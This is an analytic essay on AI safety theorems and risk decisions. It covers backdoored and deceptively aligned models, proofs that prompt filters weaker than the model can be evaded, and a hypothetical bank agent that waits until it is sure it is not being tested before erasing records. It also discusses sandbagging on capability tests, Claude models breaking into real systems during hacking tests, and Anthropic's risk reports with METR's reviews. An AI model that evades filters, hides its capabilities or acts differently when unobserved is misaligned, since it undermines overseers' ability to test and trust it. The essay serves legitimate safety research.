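Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when they are absent. The comparison is imperfect because such a model's trigger need not be random. Learning a cleaner copy from examples might also reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process created it. A defence that examines how the model reached its answer, as counting questions does for a decision tree, might transfer better. Developers can also inspect the training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. In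 the circuit construction, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

### Filters weaker than the model

Companies often put a small model in front of a large one to reject dangerous requests. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such prompt filters can fail. Its main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a chosen amount of computing time, even with many computers in parallel.

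The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of malicious prompts that can make the model produce harmful outputs. The malicious source runs about as fast as the innocent one, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell their prompts apart. The filter may query the model during its own training but cannot use the model's weights once deployed. It must also accept most innocent prompts, which excludes a filter that rejects everything.

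The gap in running time between filter and model is plausible, since companies use small filters to save money. But the theorem shows only that *some* model defeats all fast filters, and the researchers constructed that model for the purpose. They admit its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves used a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it isn't evidence that any deployed model behaves like the constructed one. The jailbreaks that testers have found within hours didn't depend on cryptography.

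Other versions of the theorem cover stronger filters by giving the attacker more help.

| Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Model and attacker share no secret | Prompt filters much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Model and attacker share a secret key | All polynomial-time prompt filters | One-way functions |
| Attacker uses the model's public key | All polynomial-time prompt filters | Public-key encryption |
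| Harm is very hard to recognise | All efficient output filters, including some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

The result in the second row holds without any unproved assumption if the attacker needs only one harmful prompt. The results in the second and third rows require a model that cooperates with malicious users. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. These filters fail against some prompts if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive the kinds of edit the filter makes. No known watermark provably survives every edit that preserves the meaning, so a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly might still work.

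The result in the last row is weaker than it looks because its proof constructs the standard of harm along with the model, much as Xu and colleagues constructed a truth to contradict every language model. No efficient computation can recognise this kind of harm, so an ordinary user could not recognise it either. The theorem might apply to a business plan whose bad effects take years to appear, but it doesn't apply to readable instructions for making a weapon, which a filter can read as easily as the user can.

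### Whether intelligence and judgment can be separate

Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their main theorem proves less than this, because it does not cover filters with as much computing time as the model. They set such filters aside because a trustworthy filter that powerful could replace the model, and because someone would still have to align the filter.

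The second reason is a real difficulty. The first is less convincing, because a filter can run for as long as the model without being as good at the model's job. A company could also run the untrusted model on a prompt in isolation and check the answer before releasing it. This would remove the gap in running time, and the company would only need to recognise a harmful answer.

The same disagreement arises over a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals, as a guardrail for systems that act. They accept that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. One possible answer is that people may want work that a system without goals is not built to do.

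A monitor that can read the model's activations does not have to repeat the slow part of a computation, because once the model has done it, the result is somewhere in those activations. Such a monitor could be much smaller than the model. It might still fail to find the result, and the theorem about obfuscated circuits shows that even a program's full description can fail to help a fast algorithm. But that is a separate obstacle, which depends on how the model's computation is obscured and not on how slow it is.

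A slow filter or an activation monitor can be a separate system from the model it judges. The main theorem does rule out relying on a filter that is much faster than the model and sees only the prompts, if the model could be one of the bad ones. It doesn't show that judgment inside the model would be enough, and testers have jailbroken models trained to refuse. In their closing reflections, Ball and colleagues write more cautiously that merging intelligence and judgment "might be necessary".

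### The refuted hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. A stronger version, SETH, states that as clauses get longer, the time needed approaches the 2^*n* steps it takes to try every assignment. In 2016 Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon.

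Ten years later, OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of *n*, which refutes both hypotheses. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali produced simpler proofs within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another a month later.

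Many lower bounds had depended on the two hypotheses. Fortnow gives the first three below in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and discussed the fourth in 2016.

| Problem | What the hypothesis implied | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest group of mutual friends among *n* people | Exponential time in *n* | ETH |
| Find *k* mutual friends among *n* people | Trying every group is essentially the best method | ETH |
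| Find two vectors at right angles among *n* | No method much faster than comparing every pair | SETH |
| Count the fewest edits that turn one text of length *n* into another | No method much faster than *n*² steps | SETH |

These bounds may still be true because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis does not make its implications false.

The new algorithm also does not speed up some famous problems that reduce to 3-SAT. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of *n* cities, still take roughly 2^*n* steps, because converting the problem to a formula creates too many variables. If 100 cities became 10,000 variables, for example, solving the formula could be slower than working on the cities directly, even with a much faster 3-SAT algorithm.

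The algorithm does not help in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's settings that the faster of the algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger formula. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the standard method for solving satisfiability problems.

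Assumptions can also turn out to be true. Fortnow's 2016 list included the unique games conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof that October. Results that assumed the conjecture now need only the assumption that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

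### Which assumptions still stand

The backdoor and filter theorems assume one-way functions or something stronger, not ETH, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is far too slow to invert a one-way function in polynomial time. If someone proved that P equals NP, one-way functions would not exist, and the theorems on undetectable backdoors and the failure of input-level defence would both rest on a false assumption. In December 2026 it was still unknown whether P equals NP, and Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

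Obfuscation is a younger assumption. Researchers showed in 2001 that an ideal version is impossible, then spent about twenty years trying to construct a weaker one, with many failed attempts. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed the weaker version from well-studied problems. The methods behind the ETH refutation have since been applied to some cryptographic problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a document written by ChatGPT with heavy prompting, derives an attack on certain versions of learning with errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. The attack would beat existing methods only at astronomical sizes, and it does not run in polynomial time.

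Time-lock puzzles can rest on different hardness assumptions. The original design assumes that nobody can shortcut a long series of squarings without knowing the factors of a large number, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could find those factors. Newer designs use a version of learning with errors, which was the subject of another AI result in November 2026. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm from Anthropic that, in theory, solves some versions with extra algebraic structure much faster. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems without that structure, and other parts of its work strengthened the case for them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography, the family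 that includes learning with errors.

The main filter theorem still stands, but it is more sensitive to modest progress than the others because it depends on how long a puzzle takes to open, not only on whether a polynomial-time method exists. If a model runs a hundred times as long as its filter, a method that opens puzzles a hundred times faster would let the filter open them too. Slightly longer inputs usually keep a one-way function secure against such a speed-up.

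In all these theorems the hardness assumption protects the attacker, so breaking it could help the people defending a model. They may not need to break it, because someone who hides a backdoor behind a hard problem could make a mistake in the construction. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026), Olejnik and Naskrecki used AI agents to find failures of this kind in eight published cryptographic constructions, each "one level above the assumption it rests on".

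## When the existence of a failing input should change a decision

A developer who learns that her model has a failing input can fix the model, restrict its use, cancel its release or do nothing. Knowing that the input exists is rarely enough to decide. She also needs to know how much harm a failure would do and how the model might receive the input. A user may enter it by accident, an attacker may search for it, or the model may behave well only until it detects it.

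### Failures that nobody looks for

When people reach failing inputs only by accident, the expected harm is the number of uses times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. Suppose an app sorts 10 million holiday photos a day into albums and puts one in 10,000 in the wrong album, and each mistake causes two cents' worth of annoyance. The expected harm is $20 a day, or $7,300 a year. If a perfect fix costs $50,000 a year, the company should accept the mistakes.

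A fix that removes every failure and costs *c* a year is worth buying if the failure rate is above *c*/(*Nh*), where *N* is the number of uses a year and *h* is the harm per failure. For the photo app, this threshold is about one in 1,460, nearly seven times the actual rate. A theorem that every classifier has failing inputs shows at most that the rate is above zero. The company already knew that from its users' complaints.

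Learning that the rate is above zero can change the decision only if the threshold is close to zero, so *Nh* must be far larger than *c*. Suppose the company adapts the software to pick out urgent X-rays in a hospital. The software reads 1,000 a day and still misses one in 10,000, but each miss now costs $100,000. The expected harm is $3.65 million a year and the threshold drops to one in 730,000. The fix is clearly worth buying, though the reason is still the measured rate.

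Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call a setting high-stakes if some failures are so catastrophic that even one during use is unacceptable. They contrast this with work on average performance in domains where no single action is catastrophic, which we can call low-stakes. The photo app is low-stakes because the company can count its mistakes and correct them later. The X-ray reader is harder to classify because a single miss can kill a patient, but the hospital can keep operating and improve the system.

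Their experiment also shows why a developer needs separate figures for accidents and attacks. They trained a filter to block any sentence from a story-writing model in which a character was injured, paid contractors to find injuries that the filter missed, and retrained it on what they found. The retraining doubled the average time that contractors with a special software tool needed for a successful attack, from 13 minutes to 26. But it did not measurably change the rate of accidents. On 100,033 ordinary story excerpts, every version of the filter missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries.

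### Failures that someone wants

An attacker has a reason to search for a jailbreak if the expected gain, *rg*, exceeds the cost of finding one, *s*. Here *g* is the value of each use, and *r* is the number of times the jailbreak works before the company blocks it.

Suppose a chatbot could explain how to open a popular electronic safe but refuses to. A jailbreak costs $20,000 to find, and a burglar would pay $500 for the instructions. No burglar will search for the jailbreak just for himself, but someone who can charge 100 burglars for access would take in $50,000. The search breaks even at 40 uses. If the company doubles the search cost to $40,000, the search is still profitable. If the company instead notices the jailbreak and blocks it within 30 uses, the seller loses money. Measuring only how long testers take to break the model would miss the effect of blocking a jailbreak quickly.

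The calculation assumes that each burglar needs his own answer, perhaps because the method depends on the safe's serial number. If one answer opens every safe, the first buyer can pass it on, and blocking the jailbreak afterwards achieves little. Dangerous information is usually like this, because people can copy an answer as easily as a prompt.

The attacker's gain is also a poor measure of the harm. A burglary worth $500 to the burglar may cost the owner $10,000. Similarly, the company may be justified in spending far more on prevention than anyone would spend on the attack. Some attackers aren't motivated by money, so only their skill and budget limit their search for a failing input.

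With many attackers, only one has to succeed. If 1,000 people each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of finding a jailbreak this year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. The harm is limited to what the finder does with the jailbreak unless she posts it, in which case all 1,000 can use it.

A training process can also search for failing inputs. Developers often use one model as a helper to score or check another, and training the second model can end up searching for inputs on which the helper fails, with millions of attempts and no extra effort. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates the risk of exploitation as high when the helper supplies the training reward, and as low to medium when people use it only to audit a model. These ratings are subjective, but they are consistent with the attacker's calculation.

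### Failures that a system waits for

Suppose a bank is considering an AI agent to manage its records. Over a one-year contract, the agent would make 100,000 decisions and save the bank $2 million. But it would also be able to permanently erase every record and backup, which would cost $10 billion.

If the only danger is an accident, the saving outweighs the expected harm as long as the agent erases the records less than once in 500 million decisions. By the 3/*m* rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 1.5 billion realistic tests without a failure, which would be expensive but conceivable for a bank.

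Now suppose the bank's advisers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that training has produced an agent that would erase the records if it were sure it was not in a test. They assume that such an agent would get an opportunity to do so during the year. The bank runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. How much this should reassure the bank depends on how often such an agent would mistake a test for a real opportunity.

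| How often a waiting agent mistakes a test for a real opportunity | Chance that it passes all 10,000 tests | Expected harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | $450 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | $3.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | $9 million |
| Never | 100% | $10 million |

The bank should hire the agent only if a waiting agent would mistake at least about one test in 6,200 for a real opportunity. The bank can't learn whether it would from the test results, which are equally clean in every row. The effort the testers' search takes doesn't settle it either, because they might work for years without producing a convincing imitation of a real opportunity, while the agent would come across a real one on the job.

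Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could succeed at going rogue "dangerous inputs". Testers cannot safely try these, so his plan for controlling an AI's motivations begins with getting it to follow instructions on safe inputs. The difficulty is ensuring that the good behaviour carries over to the dangerous ones.

The bank's calculation depends almost entirely on the advisers' guess of one in 1,000. If they had said one in a million, the expected harm would be at most $10,000, and the bank could use the agent without running any tests. A proof that training *may* produce a waiting agent doesn't help the bank choose between these figures.

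The bank can reduce the harm instead. It could delay every deletion by 30 days, using a separate system that the agent cannot alter. If staff reliably notice an attempted erasure in that time, the attempt might cost $1 million in disruption. At odds of one in 1,000, the expected harm is then $1,000, even if no test could ever expose the agent. The failing input still exists, but the setting is now much closer to low-stakes. Some actions can't be delayed this way, such as launching a missile to intercept another missile.

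### When existence is enough

A proof that a failing input exists refutes an absolute guarantee. If a company advertises that no prompt can make its chatbot explain how to open the safe, it has to withdraw the claim, though not necessarily the chatbot, once someone proves that such a prompt exists, even if nobody knows what the prompt is.

The existence of a failing input is also nearly enough to change a decision when a single failure is intolerable and something capable of finding such an input is looking for one. The threshold rate is then practically zero, and the search makes failure far more likely than it would be by chance. Nobody needs to worry about a search for the toy model's secret string if the only method is to guess 128 random bits. But anyone who relies on a search being too hard has to consider how long it will stay too hard, as with the search for the factors of RSA-2048.

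The case for changing a decision is even stronger when a failure can spread freely. For a model whose weights anyone can download, *r* has no fixed limit, so even a difficult search may eventually be worth the effort. But the failure must also be harmful enough to be worth preventing, and a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot write rude limericks is not, however widely it spreads.

Otherwise, a decision usually depends on how the options compare, and knowing that failing inputs exist doesn't help compare them if every option has some. A human guard who knows how to open the safe can also be tricked or bribed. To decide whether to replace him with the chatbot, the manufacturer needs to know which is harder to corrupt, how often each would accidentally reveal the method, and whether an attack that works once on the chatbot would work on a thousand copies of it.

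### The case for not building

Yampolskiy and others use the impossibility theorems to argue that nobody should build AI far more capable than people. The strongest version of the argument requires only that a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone, which would leave its developers no second attempt. Undecidability rules out a general procedure for certifying such systems, and tests may miss one that behaves well until testing ends. With eight billion lives at stake, a one in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. On this view, the people who want to build the system should therefore have to show that it is safe. Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that nobody had published even a rigorous argument that control is possible in principle.

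Some proponents add that control would have to last. If a system carries a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one is 37 per cent. They expect the risk to persist because machines that maintain and replace their own parts could track only a small fraction of the parts' effects on the world. Parts whose side effects helped them survive and multiply would spread, whatever the designers had intended. Since hardware doesn't need the air, food or temperatures that people need, the proponents expect the environment to drift towards conditions that would kill people.

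The usual objection is that a developer has to control only the system she builds. Proponents reply, much as Alfonseca and colleagues do, that any system worth having would fall outside the classes people can verify. That may well be true of present methods, but it is a better reason to wait until someone can show that such a system is safe than to never build one.

The argument about lasting control has a mathematical gap, because a risk that is positive every year doesn't have to add up to near-certainty. If it starts at one in 1,000 and halves each year, the total never exceeds one in 500, however long the system runs. Proponents would need to show that the risk cannot keep falling. Control also doesn't require tracking every side effect, since a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without following the air molecules. The proponents accept that the question is whether we can have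 at least as much control as we need, and showing that control is limited doesn't answer it without some estimate of how much we need.

Refusing to build the system also has drawbacks. It might delay cures for diseases, and someone less careful might build the system instead. Proponents of refusing can reply that a delayed cure may still arrive, while extinction is permanent. I don't think the theorems offer an equally good reply to the second problem, because it depends on whether governments could agree on a ban and enforce it.

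### Theorems as guides to what to change

Many researchers respond to an impossibility theorem by looking for a premise they can drop. If no procedure can certify every program, they build from components already proved safe. If feedback on answers cannot separate an honest model from a simulator, they look at the model's internals. The strongest argument for using theorems this way is that it saves years of work. Nobody has to fund a search for a universal safety checker, and researchers can ask anyone who proposes a new method which premise it drops.

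*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests a larger change of this kind, based on experience rather than a theorem. It puts the chance that researchers will never solve adversarial robustness at 35 per cent, even if "solved" means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. It therefore favours "fault-tolerant" methods, which would still work when the helper models have failing inputs. In one existing scheme, a model answers a hard question by putting easier ones to copies of itself. It has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail, whereas a model trained on a helper's rewards has an incentive to find inputs that make the helper fail. However, one bad answer could spread errors to all the others.

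Dropping a premise can also make the system less useful. A program that halts after ten steps is easy to check but may not do much. This is a serious objection to some proposals, but developers can measure the loss, just as the bank can work out what a 30-day delay would cost it.

A harder objection is that a developer who treats every theorem as a hint to drop a premise never has to stop, because there is always another premise. The natural remedy is to decide in advance which results would halt the project. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a leading company's model crossed one of the company's risk thresholds but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If he is right, companies may use theorems as an excuse to carry on, even if the theorems are good guides for researchers.

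Someone can use the same theorems both as a reason to oppose giving today's systems irreversible powers and to decide which research could later change her mind.

### What carried the conclusion in a real case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low in mid-July 2026. For each kind of misalignment, the report considers the probability that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The risk is the product of these three, much as in the photo app's calculation.

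A central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being detected. If so, the fact that Anthropic has seen no catastrophic plotting is good evidence that there is none. The company is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Mowshowitz objects that the condition could simply be the model's confidence that it isn't being tested, as with the bank's waiting agent.

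*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases, initially missed by the company, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases and missed a batch of tests that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The rate was about one incident per 120 million transcripts in the wider scan and one per 47,000 in the original search. The original search covered tests where the model could probably reach the internet, so its rate is a better guide to how often this happens when a model has both a hacking task and internet access.

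METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

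None of the theorems seems likely to have changed this conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a universal certifier, but neither organisation claimed to have one. Friedl and colleagues prove that training on correct feedback may still produce a dishonest model, but METR was not relying mainly on the training. Srivastava's bound on what clean tests can show would have strengthened METR's criticism of the methods, but it would not have weakened METR's main reason for thinking the risk low.

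The theorems are most relevant to that reason when we ask how anyone knows the models' capabilities are limited. A model that deliberately did badly on tests could look just like an incapable one, so the argument about indistinguishable twins applies here too. Anthropic's report lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities among its limitations. But a theorem that such a model could exist doesn't establish how likely it is that Anthropic has one, and "low" is a judgement about probability. Evidence from the models' training and everyday work would do more to change that judgement.

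Limited capability can also stop being a reason to call the risk low as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limits of Claude Opus 4. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 the following March, it disagreed mainly about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, given that the model might recognise them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Once a model is clearly able to carry out a catastrophic plan, reviewers will have to rely on evidence that it wouldn't, or that safeguards would stop it. The main reason for calling the risk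 low would then be subject to the limits on what clean tests can show.
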